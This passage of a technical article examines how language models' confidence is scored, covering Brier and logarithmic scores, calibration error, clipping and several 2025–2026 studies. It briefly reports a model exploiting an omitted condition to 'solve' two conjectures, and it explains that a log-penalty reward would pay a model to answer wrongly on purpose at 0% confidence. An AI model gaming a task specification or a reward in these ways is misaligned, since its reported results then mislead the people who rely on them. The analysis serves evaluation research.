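Under the over-half rule, "always 0%" gets a perfect score, and both informed forecasters score worse than both constant ones. With the 25% threshold, "overconfident and informed" comes first, because a question with a 40% success rate is labeled 1, and its forecast of 70% is closer to 1 than 40% is. "Calibrated and informed", which gives the true success rate for every question, doesn't come first under either threshold.

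Thresholds do not always increase the imbalance. If the model always solved 50 of the questions and never solved the other 950, any threshold would count 5% of the questions as known, which matches the model's accuracy. The over-half rule makes a hard test more unbalanced when many correct answers come from questions the model usually gets wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues sometimes used a threshold of 0.25 on GSM8K, because few of the problems had a success rate above 0.5. They used it for charts comparing the P(IK) of known and unknown problems, but the Brier scores in their table use 0.5 throughout. The lower threshold makes the comparison more balanced, but it counts a problem as known even if the model solves it on only 8 of 30 attempts.

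A high success rate may not indicate knowledge either. The paper credits Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked whole numbers at random from that range would be right about three times in four, so the question would count as known under either threshold.

### Scoring against the success rate

Testers who have sampled many answers can avoid the threshold by keeping the success rate itself. The procedure in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, samples 20 answers per question and keeps the share correct, which can take 21 values from 0/20 to 20/20. Yang and colleagues built a scoring method on this idea, which they call capability calibration. If pᵢ is the confidence on question i and μᵢ is the model's true success rate on it, the score is

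(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − μᵢ)²

On a question with a success rate of 0.4, an honest report of 0.4 now scores 0, and a report of 0 scores 0.16. Both scores are 0.24 lower than the expected scores against a single sampled answer. The difference is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the success rate, and it equals the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the expected Brier score against single answers, averaged over the questions, equals the score against the success rates plus the average of μ(1 − μ). In the invented test this average is 0.0339, which is the difference between the first and last columns in every row.

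The true success rate is unknown, so testers have to estimate it from k sampled answers. The estimate, written μ̂, is the share correct, and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/k. This adds noise to the score:

expected value of (p − μ̂)² = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/k

With one answer, the noise term is the full μ(1 − μ) and the formula gives the ordinary Brier score. At a success rate of 0.4, the term is 0.24 for one answer, 0.008 for 30 and 0.0024 for 100. To remove it, testers can subtract μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(k − 1) from each question's score. They divide by k − 1 rather than k because μ̂(1 − μ̂) is, on average, only (k − 1)/k of μ(1 − μ). The correction needs at least two answers per question.

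It also depends only on the graded answers, so it is the same for every method of getting confidence from the same model on the same questions, and it doesn't change their ranking. For the same reason, scoring against one answer per question gives the right ranking on average, though with more noise, so a tester who can't sample each question repeatedly can still compare methods fairly. The over-half rule can rank methods wrongly, as it did in the invented test, where it put "always 0%" ahead of the true success rates.

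Yang and colleagues checked how often the noise changes the result. They sampled 100 answers per question from three open models on seven datasets and compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence before it answers: asking it for a probability, asking whether it can answer correctly and taking the probability of "Yes", and using a linear probe. They then simulated 100,000 tests with one answer per question for each pair of model and dataset. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the best method was always the same as with the success rates. In the other six, it sometimes differed. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 12.3% of simulations on a set of 500 competition maths problems and 6.0% on 90 problems from the AIME, a harder competition. The probe was generally best for the two smaller models, while stated confidence was usually best for gpt-oss-20b.

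Success rates also help predict whether a model will solve a problem in several attempts. If the success rate is μ, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model with a success rate of 0.4 has an 87% chance of solving the problem within four attempts. The over-half rule would have labelled this problem unknown. On the 500 maths problems, Yang and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with predictions of 0% or 100% based on whether one sampled answer was correct. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the mean squared errors for a single attempt were similar, at 0.047 for the probe and 0.054 for the single answer. For 64 attempts, they were 0.013 and 0.154, respectively.

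Success rates suit confidence given before answering, such as P(IK). Yang and colleagues recommend the ordinary score for confidence in a single answer, so it suits P(True).

### Imbalance without a threshold

Accuracy still affects the Brier score when confidence is scored against success rates. The table shows the results for the linear probe on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with datasets ordered by Brier score. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and success rate, which is 1 when the questions have the same order on both measures and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

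| Dataset | Average success rate | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1.9% | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | 93.3% | 0.036 | 0.46 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 90.1% | 0.037 | 0.65 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.1% | 0.100 | 0.56 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 43.6% | 0.107 | 0.40 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 47.3% | 0.109 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 0.110 | 0.64 |

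The Brier scores improve steadily with class imbalance, that is, as the average success rate moves further from 50%. The correlations do not follow this order. SimpleQA has the best Brier score but the weakest correlation, much as GSM8K had a good Brier score but a poor AUROC in 2022. Predicting a 1.9% chance of success on every SimpleQA question would have given a Brier score of at most 0.019.

The correlation of 0.16 calls for some caution, because many SimpleQA questions probably have a measured success rate of exactly zero, and tied questions have no right order. If nine-tenths of the success rates were zero and the confidences were all different, the correlation could not exceed about 0.52.

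Qwen3-8B gives a clearer example on the same dataset, where its average success rate is 3.1%. When it was asked whether it could answer, its probability of "Yes" was far too high, which gave a Brier score of 0.601. Yang and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a never-falling curve to training questions. The Brier score improved to 0.028, but the rank correlation barely changed, from −0.056 to −0.060. The adjusted confidence still did not help identify the questions the model could answer, and nearly all of the improvement came from lowering the confidence to match the model's low success rate.

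A probe can learn the same thing and apply it to a test where it is wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on SimpleQA scored 0.026 on other SimpleQA questions, where the model's average success rate is 3.9%. On GSM8K, where the average is 95.8%, the same probe scored 0.853. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.863 on SimpleQA. To score this high, a probe must give confidence close to zero on most problems the model can solve, or close to one on most questions it can't.

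## Calibration error and overconfidence on hard questions

The probes that failed when moved between SimpleQA and GSM8K had mostly learned how often the model was right on one test. If the test stays the same, that accuracy rate is all a model needs for a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), since, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero.

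Most language models stay confident when their accuracy drops, so their calibration errors on hard tests are large. The way testers choose the questions can make these errors even larger.

### ECE when most answers are wrong

ECE is the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition with absolute gaps in place of squared ones:

ECE = (1/N) Σ nₖ |pₖ − fₖ|

Here pₖ is the average confidence in group k. ECE has no resolution term, so separating the answers that are likely to be right from the rest does not in itself improve a model's score.

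| Forecaster | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.0500 |
| Always 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Calibrated and informed | 5% | 0 | 0.0339 |
| Overconfident and informed | 16% | 0.11 | 0.0500 |

"Always 5%" and "calibrated and informed" therefore both have a perfect ECE. "Always 0%" and "overconfident and informed" have the same Brier score, but "always 0%" has the better ECE, even though its forecasts give no information about which answers are correct.

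The 0.11 in the last row is also the difference between the mean confidence of 16% and the accuracy of 5%. When every group is overconfident, pₖ − fₖ is positive throughout, the absolute value changes nothing, and the sum reduces to

ECE = mean confidence − accuracy

When every group is underconfident, as with DeepSeek's P(True) on trivia questions, ECE equals accuracy minus average confidence. As long as all the groups err in the same direction, it doesn't matter how the tester draws them, because ECE depends only on these two averages, which can be computed without any groups. If some groups are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE is larger than the difference between the averages.

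The choice of confidence groups affects the ECE more when confidence and accuracy are both low. Testers often use ten groups of equal width, which puts every confidence from 0 to 10% together. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 1% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and another 500 with 9% confidence, of which 5 are correct. The model is right less often when it is more confident, and its AUROC is about 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the average confidence and the accuracy in the 0 to 10% group are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. With separate groups for the two confidence values, the ECE would be 0.08.

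*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) warns that measuring calibration can penalize useful forecasts of rare events. In its example, forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope in a conclave of 100. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners is elected. The actual rates are 20% for the front-runners and 0% for the others, so the second forecaster is miscalibrated in both groups, even though the winner was among the five rated most likely.

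In this example, the uniform forecast has an ECE of 0 and the better-informed one has an ECE of about 0.01. The informed forecast has the better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform one (lower is better). Its ECE is higher partly because there was only one conclave. If one of the five front-runners became pope in half of many similar conclaves, the forecast of 10% for each of them would be exactly right on average, and 0.5% for each of the others would be nearly right. The informed forecast's ECE would then also be close to zero, but it could not be lower than the uniform forecast's.

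Paleka and colleagues find a different weakness in the Brier score when a test mixes rare events with evenly balanced ones. In their example, 50 questions have a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% to all the balanced questions, for a total score of 0.125. A second can't tell which rare events will happen but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the balanced questions, for a total of about 0.1, which is better. A language model that knew exactly which of its hard questions it would get right could lose to another in the same way, because perfect knowledge of the hard questions lowers the score by at most 0.0475 per question. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, a measure of calibration and the logarithmic score.

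### The 100-conjecture study

Hard questions do not always make a Brier score look good. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a case where nearly all the answers failed and the score was terrible. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. The model had to be at least 50% confident that it could settle each one in one or two focused sessions. To stop it from picking only easy targets, they required half the conjectures to be little known and half somewhat known. The model then gave each conjecture a probability of success between 50% and 99%.

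The list dates from 12 August 2026, and instances of the same model worked on all 100 problems until 1 September. They could search the literature, run computations and check one another's work. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate instance had reviewed it, and they had every proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean versions of the harder proofs assume some of the geometry, because the Lean library doesn't yet contain it.

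Thirteen problems were excluded from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, including two the model had found while preparing the list. In two more, the researchers had left out a condition and the model exploited the omission. One of these allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation true of everything. The other three turned out to have no clear true-or-false answer. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its mean confidence of 61.7% implied about 54 solutions.

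| Confidence | Problems | Mean confidence | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Mean confidence exceeds the share solved in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 equals the overall mean confidence minus the overall share solved. Khaitan and colleagues also note this, and add that the difference therefore does not independently confirm the ECE. The exclusions have little effect on the scores. On all 100 entries, with 13 counted as solved, the ECE is 0.494 and the Brier score is 0.346, compared with a Brier score of 0.351 in the main analysis.

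The paper compares the model's Brier score of 0.351 with the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every problem would give. A constant forecast of 10.3%, the share of problems the model solved, would have scored about 0.093, so the model's score was nearly four times as bad. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody knew the success rate in advance and the rules did not allow a confidence below 50%. The model solved nine of the 87 problems, so even the best permitted forecasts, 99% on the solved problems and 50% on the rest, would have scored 0.224. But the model could leave a problem off the list if it thought the chance of success was below 50%.

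Khaitan and colleagues report enough about their confidence bands to split the score into its parts, though they do not do so themselves. Reliability is about 0.267, resolution about 0.010 and uncertainty 0.093. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.350, and the small difference from 0.351 is due to variation in confidence within the bands. Miscalibration is therefore about three-quarters of the total. If the model had replaced its confidence in each band with the share it solved there, its score would have fallen to about 0.083, only 0.01 better than the constant forecast.

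Class imbalance worsens the Brier score here, whereas it improved the score on GSM8K in 2022, where the classifier's P(IK) was low for most of the problems that the model failed. Here failures make up 90% of the answers, and the model's confidence on them averaged 61%. Based on the confidence the paper lists for each solved problem, the nine successes contribute only 0.011 to the Brier score, and the 78 failures contribute the other 0.340. A model with the same pattern of confidence would have had a much better score on a test where it succeeded more often.

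The model's confidence was somewhat higher on the problems it solved, averaging 70%. The AUROC is 0.714, but with only nine successes, the margin of error includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The model solved four of the 17 problems on which its confidence was at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues suggest that a mathematician with limited computing time could use the model's confidence to decide which problems to try first. They also concede that the model may not have put equal effort into each problem. If it worked harder on the problems where its confidence was higher, its ranking would look better than it was.

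Several of the problems were closely related. One argument settled two of the nine solved problems and another settled three, so the study contains fewer than nine independent successes. This weakens the evidence about ranking more than the evidence about overconfidence, since luck on a few groups of related problems could hardly explain why the model solved 9 problems when it had predicted 54. When the model was wrong, it had often reduced the conjecture to a simpler statement and treated that as nearly a proof. On the problem where it was most confident, at 90%, its attempt ended in a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

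The study kept only forecasts of at least 50%. This selection could make a model look overconfident if its confidence contained random errors, because problems would be more likely to pass the cutoff when the errors were upward. It would not have this effect on a calibrated model. If the model can solve 60% of the problems to which it gives 60%, removing the lower forecasts does not change that. Without those forecasts, the study cannot show whether the model was equally overconfident about problems it had judged too hard.

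### The hard-easy effect

People are too sure of themselves on hard questions and often not sure enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) trace the finding to a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They look for the same effect in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis before collecting the data.

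Across six sets of questions, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and all but the smallest model were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Logic problems differ from reading questions in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone.

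In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and told that the person lived to at least a certain age. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, with wider ranges making the task easier. The researchers compare this probability with the actual one from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the luck of individual outcomes.

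When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability of success was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the probability of success rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as questions got harder. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct, and measure the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. Most of the models guessed nearly as well as possible, so their accuracy fell by about one point for each point of difficulty. For these models, the slope is zero if confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and about one if confidence does not change with difficulty.

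| Model | Mean confidence | Mean score | ECE | Slope of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

The first three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models in the study and 0.732 for the other six. All five models in the table guess ages about equally well, so they differ in what they report about their guesses.

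Claude Haiku 3 gave almost the same confidence regardless of difficulty. Its ECE almost equals the difference between its mean confidence and its mean score, so nearly every confidence group was overconfident. But a model that assigns about 80% confidence to every question is underconfident on the easiest ones, where its chance of being right is above 90%. ECE doesn't show this because it groups answers by confidence, and a group at 80% mixes hard questions with easy ones. A tester has to sort the questions by difficulty to find a hard-easy effect.

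Sorting questions by difficulty can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, and this problem has led to a long dispute about whether the effect in people is a real bias. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 questions and never solves the other 50, but cannot distinguish the two groups and gives 50% confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated over the full set, yet it will look overconfident by 50 points on the hard half and underconfident by 50 points on the easy half. The model lacks the information to separate the two halves, and this alone produces both errors.

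This is a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of an imperfect estimate to lie closer to the average than the quantity it estimates. Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the effect in people, citing Krueger and Mueller (2002). They also cite Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), who argued that a change in difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If accuracy drops and confidence drops less, overconfidence grows. Rival accounts attribute people's misjudgements of themselves to their motives, which would be an odd explanation for a language model's misjudgements.

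Regression can't fully explain the LifeEval result if it means only that the models lacked information. The question states how close the guess has to be, which indicates how hard it is. A model that made full use of this would show no hard-easy effect, and DeepSeek-R1 came close. Random error in the confidence figures could still contribute, since confidence cannot go below zero and errors around a true chance of 9.6% will tend to raise the average. But the errors would have to be very large to raise it to 34.2%. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, but add that a model may also fail to detect gaps in its knowledge.

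LifeEval consists of one kind of question, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data. That should have improved both their guesses and their confidence, so it doesn't explain why some models' confidence didn't reflect the difficulty of the questions.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

If a tester keeps only the hard half of the 100 questions in the example, the model still gives 50% to everything but gets every question wrong, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.5. It looks badly overconfident although it was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

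*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, written by experts because leading models were scoring over 90% on older tests. Before anyone could submit a question, the organizers tried it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions passed only if the models did no better than chance, according to Scale Labs' results page for the test. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this stage, and human reviewers then chose among those.

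The organizers score a new set of answers instead of those from selection, so a model may solve a question it failed earlier. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 500, and reports 50% confidence on every question. It is calibrated over all 1,000. If the tester keeps only the questions the model fails on one attempt, about 100 of the easier ones and 400 of the harder ones will remain. On a new attempt, the model will solve about 160 of these 500, or 32%, while its confidence stays at 50%. If the tester keeps only questions the model fails three times, accuracy falls to about 21%.

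A model whose confidence matched its chance of success on each question would not have this problem. If it gave 80% to the easier questions and 20% to the harder ones, the 100 easier and 400 harder questions left after selection would still have an 80% and a 20% chance of a correct answer, so its confidence would match its accuracy in both groups. Selection by failure therefore penalizes a calibrated model to the extent that its confidence does not reflect its chances on particular questions. The same effect applies to models that were not used in the selection, insofar as they fail on the same questions.

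It is hard to say how much of the overconfidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* comes from selection. More than four-fifths of the submitted questions were rejected after being tested on models. A model that gave high confidence on every submission and answered most of the rejected ones correctly could have been well calibrated overall, yet still have appeared badly overconfident on the questions that passed. Measuring this effect would require the models' confidence on the rejected questions. Selection is unlikely to be the only cause, because the models in LifeEval were also overconfident on hard questions that nobody had selected for being answered incorrectly.

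Phan and colleagues measure calibration with a root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of reliability. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups, and it was above 70% for every model in their paper. In late November 2026, the most accurate of the 55 models on the Scale Labs leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right, with an RMS error of 39%. The runner-up got 46.5% right, with an error of 20%. The table gives some of the others.

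| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

Calibration errors are much lower among the more accurate models, but those models may not be better at judging their own answers. The best model may be just as confident as one near the bottom of the leaderboard and have a lower error only because it is right more often. A model that gave 93% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of about 88% if it got 4.6% of the questions right, and about 38% if it got 54.8% right. These are almost exactly the errors on the leaderboard for the models with those accuracies.

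The runner-up has an accuracy of 46.5% and an RMS calibration error of 20%. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, so its mean confidence was at most 66.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has nearly the same accuracy but an error of 51%. Further down the table, two models with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6% have errors of 34% and 72%. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative about confidence than looking at the trend across the whole table.

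Scale Labs treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence that models make things up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that calibration error only measures how poor a model's probability estimates are after it has answered. A model could reduce the error to zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, while still inventing the same answers. The exam ranks models by accuracy and gives no credit for "I don't know", so declining to guess cannot improve a model's rank.

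In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale AI, released a new version of *HLE-Rolling*, a variant that it keeps updating. The new version corrects mistakes and continues the selection for difficulty by replacing some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. A model with the same ability and confidence as before should have lower accuracy on the new version and, if it was already overconfident, a higher calibration error.

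## The logarithmic score and other proper scoring rules

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score, but it can also look good just because nearly every answer is wrong. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confidence near 0% or 100%. A model that gives 0% confidence to even one correct answer gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score is the average of a penalty given to each answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a confidence of p, the penalty is −ln p if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, although some papers, including *WorldReasoner* (2026), drop the minus sign so that higher is better. *WorldReasoner* uses both the logarithmic score and the Brier score to evaluate language-model agents' confidence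 in their forecasts.

### The effect of accuracy

If a model gives the same confidence c to every answer and gets a share a of them right, its logarithmic score is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). As with the Brier score, the best choice is c = a, which gives

−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

This quantity is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is. It shrinks towards zero as a does.

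| Accuracy a | Best constant forecast, Brier score a(1 − a) | Best constant forecast, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |

As a model's accuracy drops from 50% to 5%, the Brier score of the best constant forecast falls by 81% and its logarithmic score by 71%. Comparing a model's logarithmic score with 0.693, the score for always giving 50%, is therefore misleading for the same reason as comparing its Brier score with 0.25. Forbes (2013) points out in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* that both rules implicitly reward a forecaster relative to a uniform baseline, which here assigns 50% each to right and wrong answers.

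The choice of rule matters more in training, where work such as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) aims to improve a model's confidence as well as its answers. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer, minus the scoring penalty, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. If it has a chance q of being correct and reports q as its confidence, its expected reward with the Brier penalty is q − q(1 − q), or q², which rises with q. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is q minus the entropy at q. A 20% chance of being correct then earns 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 if the model gives it 0% confidence. A model with less than about a 65% chance of being correct would therefore earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

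### Very low confidence

If a model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, its Brier penalty rises from 0.980 to 0.998, an increase of only 0.018. Its logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9, an increase of 2.3.

Most answers with such low confidence are wrong, so the average difference is smaller. If the true chance is 1%, reporting 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, less than 1% of the 0.0099 expected from an honest report. It raises the expected logarithmic score by 0.014, a quarter of the 0.056 expected from an honest report. The logarithmic score is therefore much better at showing whether a model can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

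| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0500 | infinite |
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1985 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0.0339 | 0.1222 |
| Overconfident and informed | 0.0500 | 0.2033 |

The logarithmic score ranks "overconfident and informed" above "always 0%", with which it ties on the Brier score, but still below "always 5%". Overconfidence adds 0.081 to the logarithmic score, and about three-quarters of this comes from the 900 answers that were given a 10% probability of being correct when only 1.11% were. With the Brier score, more than half of the penalty for overconfidence comes from the 100 picked answers.

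Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that forecasters should replace the Brier score with the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened. On the same data, the likelihood and the logarithmic score rank forecasts identically. His main example, which Hoessly repeats, is an event with a 10% chance, for which the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 25%. Jewson thinks an infinite penalty is right when an event given a 0% chance happens, because nobody can be completely certain.

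However, a single infinite penalty makes a forecaster's whole score infinite, no matter how good its other forecasts are. If "calibrated and informed" still gave 40% to the 100 picked answers but rounded its 1.11% on the others down to 0%, its Brier score would barely change. But its logarithmic score would become infinite, the same as for "always 0%", even though it would still pick out 40 of the 50 correct answers.

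### Clipping

Testers usually avoid infinite scores by clipping, or replacing probabilities below some small limit with the limit itself. The limits vary widely. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language-model agents to forecast events, gives a limit of 10⁻³, while *RCProb* (2026), on extracting rules from statistical models, uses 10⁻¹⁵. The table shows how the limit affects the scores of "always 0%" and the rounded forecaster just described, when the tester also caps confidences at 1 minus the limit.

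| Limit | Always 0% | 40% on the picked answers, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.240 | 0.122 |
| 0.1% | 0.346 | 0.137 |
| One in a million | 0.691 | 0.205 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.727 | 0.413 |

"Always 5%" scores 0.1985 with any of these limits. It loses to the rounded forecaster if the limit is 1% or 0.1% and beats it if the limit is one in a million, so the tester's choice of limit decides which forecaster looks better. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of human forecasters who often gave 0% or 100%, uses the Brier score because it is hard to justify one adjustment over another. When a model states its confidence in whole percentages, 0% could mean anything below 0.5%, which is some reason to set the limit near 0.5%. A tester who has to clip can at least report the score with several limits.

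Grading errors are another reason for a fairly high limit. Paleka and colleagues show that when some outcomes are recorded wrongly, clipped probabilities can get a better logarithmic score than the true ones. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of settling forecasting questions. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of being right and the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers. Most of the answers marked correct will then be wrong, and a model that honestly reports 0.1% will receive a penalty of 6.9 for each of them.

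The method of clipping also matters. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which uses the logarithmic score as a training reward, clips the confidence at both ends, so all confidences below the lower limit receive the same reward for a given outcome. The rule is still proper, but no longer strictly proper. The *AlphaBet* rule applies the limit only to the probability of what actually happened, which makes it improper. A report of 0% receives no penalty when the answer is wrong, and when the answer is correct it receives the same penalty as a report at the limit. With a limit of 1%, "calibrated and informed" could improve its score from 0.122 to 0.113 by reporting 0% instead of the true 1.11%.

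### Scores as averages over decisions

The two scores also differ in which decisions they reflect. Suppose a person accepts every answer with a confidence of at least c and rejects the rest. The loss is c for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − c for rejecting a correct one, so accepting an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being correct is at least c. A threshold of 5%, for example, suits someone for whom missing a correct answer is 19 times as bad as accepting a wrong one.

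Now add up the costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The person rejects a correct answer with confidence p at every threshold above p, and accepts a wrong answer with confidence p at every threshold up to p. The totals are

correct answer: ∫ (1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²/2
wrong answer: ∫ c dc from 0 to p = p²/2

Each is half the Brier penalty, so the Brier score is twice the average decision cost when all thresholds count equally, a result that *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also states. If each threshold instead has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals become

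correct answer: ∫ dc/c from p to 1 = −ln p
wrong answer: ∫ dc/(1 − c) from 0 to p = −ln(1 − p)

These are the logarithmic penalties. Other weights give other proper scores. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues.

The logarithmic score's weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Thresholds between 1% and 10% count for slightly more than those between 50% and 90%, while in the Brier score they count for less than a quarter as much. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the logarithmic weights have no finite total. "Always 0%" therefore has an infinite score, because it rejects correct answers even at thresholds so low that almost any chance of being correct would justify accepting them.

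The next table gives the total decision cost for the 1,000 invented answers at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Always 0% | Always 5% | Calibrated and informed | Overconfident and informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 19 | 11 | 19 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When a model is rarely right, good confidence estimates help mainly at low thresholds. "Calibrated and informed" never gives more than 40%, so above that threshold it rejects everything, just as "always 0%" does. Above 70%, all four forecasters reject everything. A mathematician who could save 50 hours of work by spending one hour checking a proof should check any proof with at least a 2% chance of being correct, and would benefit from informed confidence. A program that needs 95% confidence before it acts would not benefit from any of the four forecasters.

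A tester can choose weights to suit the decision. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores language-model agents on the chance of eventual success they give at each step of a task. It uses a family of weights proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), in which α = β = 1 gives the Brier score and the logarithmic score is a limiting case. It also reports results for an asymmetric member with α = 2 and β = 4, whose weight is highest at a threshold of 25%. This member puts 66% of its weight on thresholds below 40%, compared with 40% for the Brier score. But it puts only 8% on thresholds below 10%, compared with 10% for the Brier score, so it would not suit the mathematician.

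### The dispute over usefulness

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue that the Brier score can favour the wrong medical test when a disease is uncommon. In their main example, 20% of cancer patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly safe, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so doctors should prefer a test that misses few cases. One test finds 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the patients without spread. The other test gets a better Brier score because it wrongly flags only 5% of those patients, even though it finds only half of the cases.

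If a positive result counts as 100% and a negative one as 0%, the first test has a Brier score of 0.41 and the second 0.14. Replacing each result with the actual chance of disease among patients with that result gives 0.139 for the first test and 0.117 for the second, so the second is still better. Assuming that nobody has the disease ("always 0%") scores 0.20, and operating on everyone ("always 100%") scores 0.80.

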